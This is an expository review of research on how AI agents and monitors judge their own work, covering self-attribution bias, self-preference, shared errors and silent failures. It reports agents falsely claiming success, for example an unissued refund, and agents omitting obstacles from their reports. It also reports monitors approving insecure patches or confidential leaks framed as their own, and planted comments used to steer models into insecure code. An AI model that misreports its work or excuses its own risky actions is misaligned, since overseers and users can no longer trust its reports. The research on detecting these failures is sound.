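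Experimental results can also mislead an agent. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) studied agents that ran experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. In one machine-learning task, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real. Rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did, so an agent that accepted a good result without repeating it was often building on random variation.

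### Household tasks

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, similarly compared agents' estimates before, during and after a task, but outside coding. Eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, controlled an agent in a simulated home on 100 tasks such as finding and eating bread. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or an object drop without an error message. The agent had to list the task requirements it would meet, or had met, and state the probability that its list was exactly right.

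The models were again overconfident, but all eight judged better after the work than before it. Their lists were more accurate and their expected calibration error (ECE) was lower, falling from 0.34 to 0.13 for Sonnet and from 0.49 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is probably because the agent received a new image and a record of nearby objects after each action, so it could see what had happened, whereas the coding assessors saw a patch but not what it did when run.

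Models' stated confidence after the household tasks had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86. These figures measure how well confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones, so they are not comparable with the coding figures. A model that correctly and confidently reports a failure scores well. Yang and colleagues also rescaled the stated confidence and tested the result on held-out tasks. For judgements made after the task, rescaling lowered the ECE from 0.33 to 0.10 for Gemini but left it at 0.09 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

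Self-confirmation was common during the tasks. In the last third of the work, the models overestimated their current progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one run, the agent dropped a piece of bread, and the model concluded from the agent's empty hand that the agent had eaten it, even though the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger level had not changed. Such mistakes also affected the forecast of the final result. When a false report of progress coincided with a revised forecast, expected completion rose by 31 points on average and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.

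## How ratings change when a model sees an action as its own

Kaddour and colleagues ran their coding assessors as separate agents, so nothing in the assessors' conversations presented the patch as their own work. Some developers use a simpler arrangement, in which they let the agent finish a task and then ask it in the next message whether the result is correct or safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Models rated the same action as safer and more correct when the conversation presented it as theirs, which the researchers call self-attribution bias.

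### One action in three places

Khullar and colleagues held the action constant and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a fresh conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn condition, the model produced the action and rated it within one reply. In the next-turn condition, the action appeared in the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

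The researchers also varied who produced the action. Sometimes the model rated an action it had generated itself. Other times, they pasted an action from another model or a person into the model's side of the conversation, so that it looked like the model's own.

The code tests used issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, taken from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Models wrote a patch for each issue and rated its correctness out of 10, and the project's own tests showed which patches worked. In a second test, on security, the researchers planted comments in the project files that steered the models towards insecure code. They kept only the patches where this succeeded, so a good monitor should have rated all of them poorly.

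Two further tests covered computer use. One had 200 written scenarios, half about phishing or scam emails, with actions the tested models had not chosen. The other simulated an office assistant that could forward confidential documents to outsiders. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

### Lower accuracy on the model's own code

When the monitor rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the two sets of ratings overlapped more.

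The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but according to the chart's caption, GPT-5 wrote and rated the code, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated it as an outsider. On either reading, the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 comes from one model rating its own code in two ways. But Khullar and colleagues also compare the 0.89 with an AUROC of 0.99 for code that the monitor had not written. If the caption is right, that comparison involves two monitors, and differences between them may explain part of the gap. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this comparison, because when models rated each other's patches as well as their own, the ratings rose most for their own.

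Khullar and colleagues' baseline accuracy in fresh contexts is also surprisingly high. Kaddour and colleagues' assessors, who also worked in fresh contexts, did little better than chance on a harder benchmark. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each patch in a single pass, which probably made the failing patches easier to recognise. If a critic is already close to chance in a fresh context, its accuracy has much less room to fall.

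### Insecure patches and risky actions

In one of the security settings, the monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. If the planted comments were still in the conversation when the monitor rated the patch, they could have influenced the rating as well as the code, separately from any effect of self-attribution. The comparison across models suggests that the comments were not the main cause, because ratings rose much less for patches by other models placed in the same position.

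In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the conversation presented the disclosure as the model's own action. Reversals in which the model rated its own action as riskier were five to ten times rarer. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a milder effect. After the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they rated it in isolation.

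Khullar and colleagues left out cases in which a model denied taking the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. The model would probably have rated many of those harmful actions harshly, so leaving out these cases may make the bias look larger than it is.

The effect was weaker and less consistent for ethics essays and factual questions. The paper's text reports that models mostly rated essays as less harmful when the prompt attributed the essays to them, but its table, as labelled, shows seven of ten models becoming harsher. (The signs in the table may be reversed.)

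### What changes the bias and what doesn't

Telling models who wrote an action had little effect on their ratings. In fresh conversations, Khullar and colleagues showed models an insecure patch and attributed it to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings typically varied by no more than half a point out of 10. The large shifts appeared only when the model had generated the patch itself and the patch was in its own turn.

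Stated authorship mattered more in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). A model answered a question and then had a chance to change its answer, with its first answer either visible or hidden. It tended to stick with its first answer when it could see it. This tendency disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model. It then changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the first answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. The two results are compatible because Khullar and colleagues changed the stated author in fresh conversations, where there was little bias to remove. Telling a model that work is someone else's may still help when the conversation suggests that the work is its own.

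Khullar and colleagues also varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. Longer reasoning sometimes weakened it, and they suggest this was because the extra text made the interaction look less like one the model would have produced.

Tests on other models' actions mostly don't reveal the problem. Developers often evaluate a monitor on a fixed set of recorded actions, because they can label the set once and reuse it. Suppose a next-turn monitor scores another model's failing patches at 5 or below and its working patches at 7 or above, so the developer decides to approve everything above 6. If the monitor rates its own failing patches two points higher, some of them will pass, and the developer could not have predicted this from the recorded test. In the 200 computer-use scenarios, however, ratings shifted noticeably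 even though the models had not chosen the actions.

### A fresh context and its cost

As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues propose copying the transcript and the action into a new context and asking for the rating there. This takes more computation than asking a follow-up question in the original conversation. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache, so it can answer a follow-up question by processing only the few new tokens. A monitor in a new context can't use the agent's cache and has to read the material again.

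The number of tokens this takes depends on what the monitor reads. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) estimates about 5,000 tokens for a finished piece of work and the review prompt, compared with more than 50,000 for the conversation that produced the work. If a run grows steadily to 50,000 tokens over 30 steps, a monitor that rereads the whole trajectory at every step processes 775,000 tokens. A monitor with its own cache could read each new step once, for a total of roughly 50,000.

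Song also tested whether a fresh context improves reviews, planting five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not a significant difference (p = 0.26). A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than the fresh one.

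The first version of Song's paper claimed a broader advantage. Song withdrew part of that claim after finding that the fresh session ranked first in only one of three runs and excluding a set of reviews whose origin was uncertain. The original sessions also produced reviews in Korean and the fresh ones in English, which could have affected the comparison.

The study may understate the benefit of a fresh context because the errors were planted after the model wrote the text, and self-attribution bias is weak for content that a model did not generate in the conversation. Still, the fresh reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors. Kaddour and colleagues' assessors also had fresh contexts and remained heavily overconfident, so much of the problem with self-evaluation must have other causes.

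### Four reasons to approve a faulty patch

A critic may approve its own model's faulty work for at least four reasons, which are easy to confuse. Self-attribution bias depends on how the conversation presents the work. Self-preference leads a model to favour its own outputs more than their quality justifies, even when nothing identifies the author. Self-confirmation can affect a critic's review of anyone's reasoning, not just its own. Finally, the critic may share the agent's errors because both are the same model and lack the same knowledge.

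An experiment could separate these by changing one thing at a time. The table gives invented approval rates for failing patches. Every patch except the last includes its author's explanation of why it works, and every review after the first takes place in a new conversation.

| What the critic reviews | Failing patches approved | What the drop from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Its own patch, in the original conversation | 50% | |
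| Its own patch, in a fresh conversation | 35% | Self-attribution bias (15 points) |
| Another model's patch with the same mistake | 28% | Self-preference (7 points) |
| Another model's patch with a mistake that the critic's model rarely makes | 15% | Shared errors (13 points) |
| The same patch without the explanation | 10% | Self-confirmation (5 points) |

The mistakes in the third and fourth rows would have to be equally hard for outside critics to spot, or approval could drop between those rows because the mistakes were easier to spot. The experiment would also need to include working patches, because if approval of those fell just as much from row to row, the critic would only have become stricter. The effects may also interact, so making the changes in a different order could give somewhat different effect sizes.

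### Self-preference after a fair comparison

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng drew attention to self-preference in 2024 with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defining it as a model scoring its own outputs higher than others' when human annotators consider them equally good. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from that of other models and people at better than chance. Training that made a model better at recognising its own text also increased its self-preference.

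Later studies measured harmful self-preference on questions with known answers. A judge compares a right answer with a wrong one that the judge's own model wrote, and a vote for the wrong answer counts as bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a flaw in this measure. The judge has already failed these questions, so they are hard for it, and it may be guessing. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is then the difference

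$$P(\text{vote for own wrong answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's wrong answer})$$

where the competing answer is the same both times. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.5% of the vote. The control reduced this to a difference of 0.3 points. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0%, and a difference of 19.3 points remained.

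Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. That average is somewhat too high because it appears to cover 50 combinations of judge and dataset, including 16 in which the control removed more than 100% of the self-preference because the judge favoured the other model's wrong answer. Capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. For GPT-4 on news summaries, the kind of task on which the 2024 study had reported self-preference, the difference was 18 to 23 points in the other model's favour.

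The remaining bias is probably real, at least in some models. On MMLU, the difference rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the smallest model tested to 19.3 for the largest, although the largest had only 50 wrong answers to test. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. The results were consistent with the main ones, so a mistaken belief about the answer can't be the whole explanation. Having the judge reason step by step reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

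Most of these judges are old. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found much larger effects in some newer ones. Twelve models judged whether programs would pass particular tests, with no indication of who had written the programs. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the program was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. The ratio was 6 for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ratios exaggerate the practical effect for accurate judges. Because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, it rarely marked unrelated models' failed tests as passed, and a few extra mistakes on its own programs could produce a large ratio.

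Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures were harder to judge. They sorted the programs by how accurately all twelve models had judged them, and GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is close to no bias. On a separate test of instruction-following, combining the verdicts of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

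GPT-5's result could also arise if it misreads a programming problem, writes a program that follows the misreading, and then judges the program by the same misreading. Other judges might easily find the mistake in that program, so sorting by average difficulty would not remove the effect. Comparing the program with other models' programs that make the same mistake would help, as it did for Roytburg and colleagues.

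Not every model favours its own work. For *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), several models wrote deliberately flawed test questions, then checked their own and one another's. On one of the two datasets, models passed an average of 91.0% of their own questions and 82.1% of others'. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse, with pass rates of 75.7% for self-evaluation and 97.3% for cross-evaluation.

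### Accepting what the author or an earlier check concluded

To isolate self-confirmation, a researcher should give the critic another author's work, so that it has no work of its own to favour. The researcher then adds or removes a conclusion that the critic could simply accept, leaving the work itself unchanged. Telling assessors to look for bugs, as Kaddour and colleagues did, is a rougher test because it also changes their instructions.

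In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues took fixed pieces of code and added information such as the author's identity or an earlier automated analysis's verdict that the code was safe or vulnerable. This information swayed all eight models, but they concluded that it mainly changed how willing a model was to flag code, rather than how well it distinguished vulnerable code from safe code. In Khullar and colleagues' code test, by contrast, self-attribution bias made the monitor worse at telling good patches from bad.

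The evidence on more elaborate claims is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study in which misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over several attempts, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. It also cites a test of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. Neither study shows whether a critic looked for evidence to support the claims or trusted what it read. To find out, researchers would have to record which files the critic opened and which tests it ran, with and without the added conclusion.

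### Errors that the agent and critic share

A critic can miss an error if it has the same false belief as the agent, even when it works in a fresh context, has no preference for its own work and is prompted to find faults. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in models that answer questions about recordings. They collected 3,872 reasoning traces from six models and used two other models and human reviewers to label every step as right or wrong. The same six models then judged the steps without being told which traces were theirs.

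Four of the six models judged their own traces less accurately than the other models' traces. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best critics of the six. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model fails in similar ways when it generates a trace and when it checks one. For example, a model that wrongly detects a dog bark in a recording may detect it again when it checks the claim.

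This evidence is suggestive, but there are other explanations. The stronger models may make subtler mistakes, which every critic would find harder to catch. Comparing a model's judgments with those of an equally good outside critic on the same traces could rule this out. The accuracy score also combines missed errors with false alarms, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a model rated its own work leniently.

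Giving the critic the missing knowledge would be a more direct test. Suppose an agent writes code that wrongly assumes a library function returns its results in order, and a critic built on the same model approves the code. If the critic rejects the code once the function's documentation is in its prompt, it first approved the code because it lacked that knowledge. If it still approves, the approval has another cause. A critic from another model family may not have the same gap in knowledge, but it can if both models learned from similar data.

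## Agents that report success when the task has failed

A critic built on a different model can still be misled by the agent's account of its work. Suppose an airline passenger asks a customer-service agent to change a booking and refund the difference. The agent looks up the booking, then tells the passenger that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card. But it never called the tool that changes bookings, so the airline's database is unchanged.

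Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it a false success when an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's state shows otherwise. It is one kind of silent failure, in which a run goes wrong without a crash or an error message. For example, a passenger may not learn that a refund failed until the money doesn't arrive.

### How common false success is

Advani studied 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program scores each run by comparing the final state of the environment with the correct one, regardless of what the agent wrote.

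Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs with search patterns that looked for phrases in the agent's closing message. A run counted as a false success if the agent claimed completion ("has been processed"), and as an honest failure if it admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer to a person. By this measure, 36% of the failures were false successes, 44% were honest and the rest were ambiguous. False successes made up about 6% of all runs.

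A manual check of 200 labels agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time. However, the patterns match claims of completion in failed runs, whether or not those claims are true. The category therefore includes more than runs where the agent left the database untouched. For example, it would also include an agent that issued a refund to the wrong card.

GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, did so in 79%. In its reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. False successes made up 45 to 47% of failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can verify them, but the evidence is 15 cases from one set of tasks.

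### Five judges on tau2-bench

Advani then tested whether prompted critics could tell false successes from real ones. Five models judged about 100 runs of each kind under five conditions: with the whole transcript, without the closing message, with a checklist, with all the agent's messages removed, and with an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. In a sixth condition, three of the models also received the full task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken. The table shows the AUROC for three of the six conditions.

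| Judge | Whole transcript | Closing message removed | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

No combination scored above 0.65. With so few runs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the small differences between prompts mean little. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.

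Judges favoring their own work can't explain these results. Of the five judges, only Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the agents, and it had the highest score. GPT-4o had no runs of its own to judge and did no better than chance.

### Why honest failures looked worse

Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident the judge was. Advani turned the two answers into a failure score, so that "completed" with 90% confidence became 0.1 and "not completed" with 90% confidence became 0.9. When a false success was paired with an honest failure, the false success had the higher score in only 18 to 30% of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt. A good judge would give both high scores, because both are failures.

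The judges correctly identified failures that the agent admitted, for example by writing "I'm unable to process this refund." When the agent wrote "your refund has been processed" but the refund had failed, the judges tended to accept the claim, which is a simple form of self-confirmation.

In a small experiment, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to claim success, leaving the rest of each run unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases. The wording alone can therefore reverse a verdict, though it usually did not. The judges were also poor at working out from the agent's actions whether the task was done. Given only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results, with none of the agent's own text, the best judge reached 0.605.

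### What the trained detector reads

Advani's alternative is a simple text classifier. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, gives more weight to those that few runs contain, and learns from labelled runs which ones point to false success. On tau2-bench, its most useful terms included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". A version built from decision trees had an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for an LLM judge.

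Some of this advantage comes from how the runs are labeled. A failed run counts as a false success only if its closing message contains a phrase like "successfully" or "has been", whereas a successful run can end in any words. A classifier can exploit this difference without detecting any failure. Advani found that removing the 30 most useful phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and that a classifier without the closing message did nearly as well as one with it. These results suggest that the classifier doesn't depend much on the phrases. But the first check, and apparently the second, split the runs at random, so runs of the same task appeared in both training and test data. The classifier could have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

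An honest failure becomes a false success, by Advani's definition, when its closing message is rewritten to claim success, but the detector switched to that label in only 10 of 50 such cases. It seems to rely on what false successes in these tasks usually look like rather than on the mismatch between claim and result. It also transferred poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.67 when trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs or the reverse.

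Advani reports that if a company reviews the most suspicious 10% of runs, the detector finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so it is the better comparison, and it still favours the detector, which scores 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

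### The gap on AppWorld

The gap looks much larger on AppWorld, a set of simulated app tasks, where the best judge scored 0.537 and the detector 0.953. The agents finished these tasks by recording "success" or "fail" in a database instead of writing a closing message, so Advani could label false successes without relying on wording. The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

The detector read only the list of calls to the apps. Runs that ended in a false success contained many lookups, such as repeated requests for payment history or saved cards. Honest failures contained repeated attempts to place an order, or further calls after the agent had reported its result. The judges read the same kind of list. GPT-4o reached its score of 0.537 when the prompt also included the task and a warning that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change.

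Every run in this test had failed. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer "no" each time. Its AUROC for separating runs the agent had recorded as "success" from those recorded as "fail" would be about 0.5, unless its confidence happened to differ between the two groups. So 0.537 is not evidence of a bad judge. The detector instead predicted which result the agent had recorded, which a monitor could look up.

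A company would want to know which of the recorded successes were real. Advani's counts imply that these agents recorded "success" in 2,014 runs and had failed in 1,425 of them, or 71%. The test left out the other 589 runs, so it can't show whether either method would have distinguished them from the failures.

The low scores do carry some information. Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0.274 with the warning in its prompt, so it rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, much as on tau2-bench. Advani suggests that judges took long lists of calls as a sign of success. But on the easiest tasks, honest failures had more calls than false successes, averaging 37 against 23, which fits badly with that explanation. Perhaps the judges correctly saw repeated orders and restarts as signs of trouble.

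### Run length and internal activations

Naagarajan and Streif compared a prompted judge with monitors that need no labelled failures. Their agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and attempted tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. It succeeded in 64 of 660 runs. Most of its failures were omissions, in which it stopped early and politely transferred the customer to a human. Advani would class most of these as honest failures, so the two studies cover different kinds of silent failure.

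| Monitor | Both sets of tasks | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (Mistral Small 24B) | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Difference in text from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Difference in activations from successful runs | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Since 90% had failed, most of its labels were correct, but they didn't help identify the successes. For a fairer test, Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by the probability that the model assigned to its "failure" answer, which gave the 0.433 in the table. They tried only one prompt format for that score, so better prompts might have improved it.

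This judge erred towards rejection, whereas Advani's judges erred towards approval. Both errors could come from judging a run by its ending, which would lead a judge to pass runs that end with a claim of success and fail runs that end with a hand-off. Self-preference is again an unlikely explanation, because a Mistral model was judging a Llama model.

Counting steps worked better than the judge on airline tasks, where failing agents tended to work for longer before giving up. The count was much less useful on shop tasks, where failing runs contained slightly less text than successful ones, so a monitor based on length has to be fitted to each type of task.

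The best monitor used the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it processes text. Naagarajan and Streif recorded the activations of the model's final layer just before each of the agent's actions, which gave $d = 4096$ numbers per step. From the successful runs they calculated the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each number. If $h_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th number at step $t$, the step's score is

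$$z_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_{t,i}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

If a step had only three numbers, lying 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from their means, its score would be $\sqrt{(1+4+4)/3}$, or 1.73. A run gets the score of its most unusual step, so a run whose steps score 0.9, 1.1 and 1.73 gets 1.73. An operator can set the alarm at a level that, say, 10% of successful runs exceed.

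A long run has more chances to contain an unusual step, so this score partly measures length. When Naagarajan and Streif statistically controlled for transcript length, the score's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. The score's lead over transcript length was statistically significant. Its lead over the number of steps was smaller, and they did not report a test of it, but the confidence intervals for the score and the number of steps overlap.

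The method also did worse on the failures that are hardest to see. Among runs in which no tool had returned an error, the AUROC was 0.624. On school-level maths problems, where a silent failure is a confident wrong answer, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across four models. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have. Operators also need a new set of successful runs for each agent and type of task, though in one test five runs worked almost as well as 21.

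Even a monitor that ranks runs fairly well produces many false alarms when failures are rare. A version that combined activations with text and tool errors caught 63% of failures while flagging 10% of successful runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, it flags about 32 failures and 95 successes, so only about a quarter of the flagged runs are failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such monitors to choose which runs a person should review first.

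### Naming the faulty step without reading the run

Simple rules can look even better at locating an error. On three sets of runs by Llama agents, always picking the last step as the faulty one was right 67 to 96% of the time. A GPT-4o judge that read the runs did worse on all three sets.

The rule did well because of how Naagarajan and Streif labelled the runs. For each failure, they replayed the agent's changes to the database up to a given step, applied the correct actions from there, and checked whether the database could still reach the right final state. They labelled the first step after which it couldn't as the decisive one. But only 66 of 596 failures in their larger collection had such a step. In the others, the agent never did anything irreversible, so they labelled the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

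On the 38 failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay, the best such rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. The judges' low scores also came partly from how the decisive step was defined. Mistral Small identified the labelled step in 41% of the smaller Llama model's failed airline runs, and in 85% when Mistral Small's prompt explained that giving up counts as the decisive step.

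These results suggest comparing any critic that is claimed to find the step where a run went wrong with the best rule that ignores the run's content. On the algorithm-generated half of the Who&When benchmark, always naming the second step is right 26% of the time. Four of the five plain models that Sun and colleagues tested there did worse than that, though all five did better with DS-MCM's memory.

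### What a transcript can't show

Naagarajan and Streif object to their own test of the judge because the transcript may not show whether the agent succeeded. Suppose one passenger asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid, and another asks for one that the rules allow. The agent transfers both to a person and changes nothing. The first run is a success and the second is a failure, but their transcripts can be almost identical. A judge given neither the rules nor the correct final state has to guess which run succeeded.

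The objection is weaker for a clear false success. If an agent says it issued a refund but the transcript contains no call to the refund tool, a careful reader can see that the claim is false. When Advani's judges had the full specification, they could also compare the agent's calls with the list of expected actions, yet they still scored no higher than 0.632. Advani concludes that the judges had the information but failed to use it.

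That conclusion goes a little too far. The result shows that adding the specification to a quick judgement doesn't help, but a slower judge with the complete record might do better. The prompt with the specification told the judges to reply with only a verdict and a confidence, so they couldn't write out a comparison of a long transcript with a list of actions. The test also left out the two reasoning models, which might have worked through the comparison before answering. Advani's text version of the runs cut each tool result to 300 characters, so if the judges read that version, they may not have seen details that decided the outcome.

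Another weakness of text-based monitors is that their performance depends on who wrote the rest of the conversation. When Naagarajan and Streif changed the model playing the customer from GPT-4o to an open model, the AUROC of their text-based monitor dropped from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of their activation-based monitor rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. A text-based monitor that works well with simulated customers could therefore fail with real ones.

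A judge that could query the database could look up the booking and see whether the refund was there, instead of inferring this from the conversation. Naagarajan and Streif point out that this is more expensive, and neither they nor Advani tested it. Such a judge should catch false claims fairly easily, because it would know from the claim what to look for. It would still need the airline's rules to decide whether the agent should have given the refund, and it couldn't tell that the agent had left out a change unless it knew that the change was due.

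### Agents that leave out obstacles

An agent can also mislead a critic without claiming anything false. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of the two models, reports that in two tests both left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation, quotes OpenAI as describing them as "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting their work. On most other alignment tests, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

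Advani's judges spotted honest failures easily because the agents admitted them. A critic that reads only the final report has no such admission to go on when the agent leaves out that it failed to open the file. A critic with the full trajectory could still find the failed attempt if it looked.

OpenAI also found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Better instructions to the agent may be an easy way to give a critic more information, although the critic still has to rely on the agent's report for any obstacle that left no trace in the record.

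## Tracking uncertainty through a long run

A critic that reads the finished record finds a failure only after the agent has spent the time and money. To stop or redirect a run earlier, an operator needs a signal while the agent is still working. One candidate is step-level uncertainty, the agent's uncertainty about a single decision, such as which search to run next. It is hard to infer run-level uncertainty, which concerns whether the whole task will succeed, from uncertainty at each step, because an agent can recover from a doubtful step or build confidently on an early mistake.

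### Confidence halfway and at the end

*Last Step Matters*, an August 2026 study from Zhejiang University and Ant Group, tracked agents' uncertainty through long research tasks. The agents ran on five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, and made eight attempts at each of 646 questions from BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They could make up to 80 tool calls per run to search Google and open pages, and the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100 with every call.

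The last confidence score stated in a run separated right answers from wrong ones well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. The best measure based on token probabilities averaged about 0.70. For two of the models, the researchers also tested ten measures of agreement among eight attempts at the same question. Stated confidence beat all ten on both BrowseComp sets, although it needs only one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, several of the ten did better than stated confidence. The best reached 0.82 for GLM-4.7, compared with 0.74 for the model's stated confidence.

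Halfway through a run, none of the signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Taking a running minimum of the confidence scores raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

The wording of the main prompt could explain some of this. The model is asked to estimate how likely the next action is to return relevant information, and it can correctly give a high estimate for a search on a question it will never solve. But the researchers also tried two prompts that had the model estimate the chance of reaching the right answer along the current path. With Qwen3.5-122B on the two BrowseComp sets, the result was again weak for most of the run and strong at the end.

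### Path switching

The study attributes the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. For one BrowseComp question, an agent had to identify a person who was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It found the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, in seven steps.

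| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a headmaster who became an ambassador in the 1970s | 70 |
| 2 | Repeat the search in other words | 65 |
| 3 | Search for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60 |
| 4 | Search for the laureate, the headmaster and the ambassador together | 55 |
| 5 | Open the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85 |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from Bartels's school | 90 |
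| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95 |

Confidence fell for four steps in a run that succeeded. The low scores were reasonable because those searches were unproductive, but the agent then abandoned them. A monitor that intervened whenever confidence dropped below 80 would have interrupted all four steps.

Switching is common on such questions. A search for phrases like "try a different approach" found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The true figures are probably higher, because the search missed about a quarter of the switches that people marked by hand. Before the last switch of a run, confidence had almost no correlation with whether the answer would be right. Five steps after that switch, the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5.

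This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The steps after the last switch also come nearest the end of the run, when the agent has seen the most evidence, so confidence might improve late in a run even without switches. Humanity's Last Exam is a partial check, since only 37% of its runs contained a detected switch, but mid-run confidence was weak there too.

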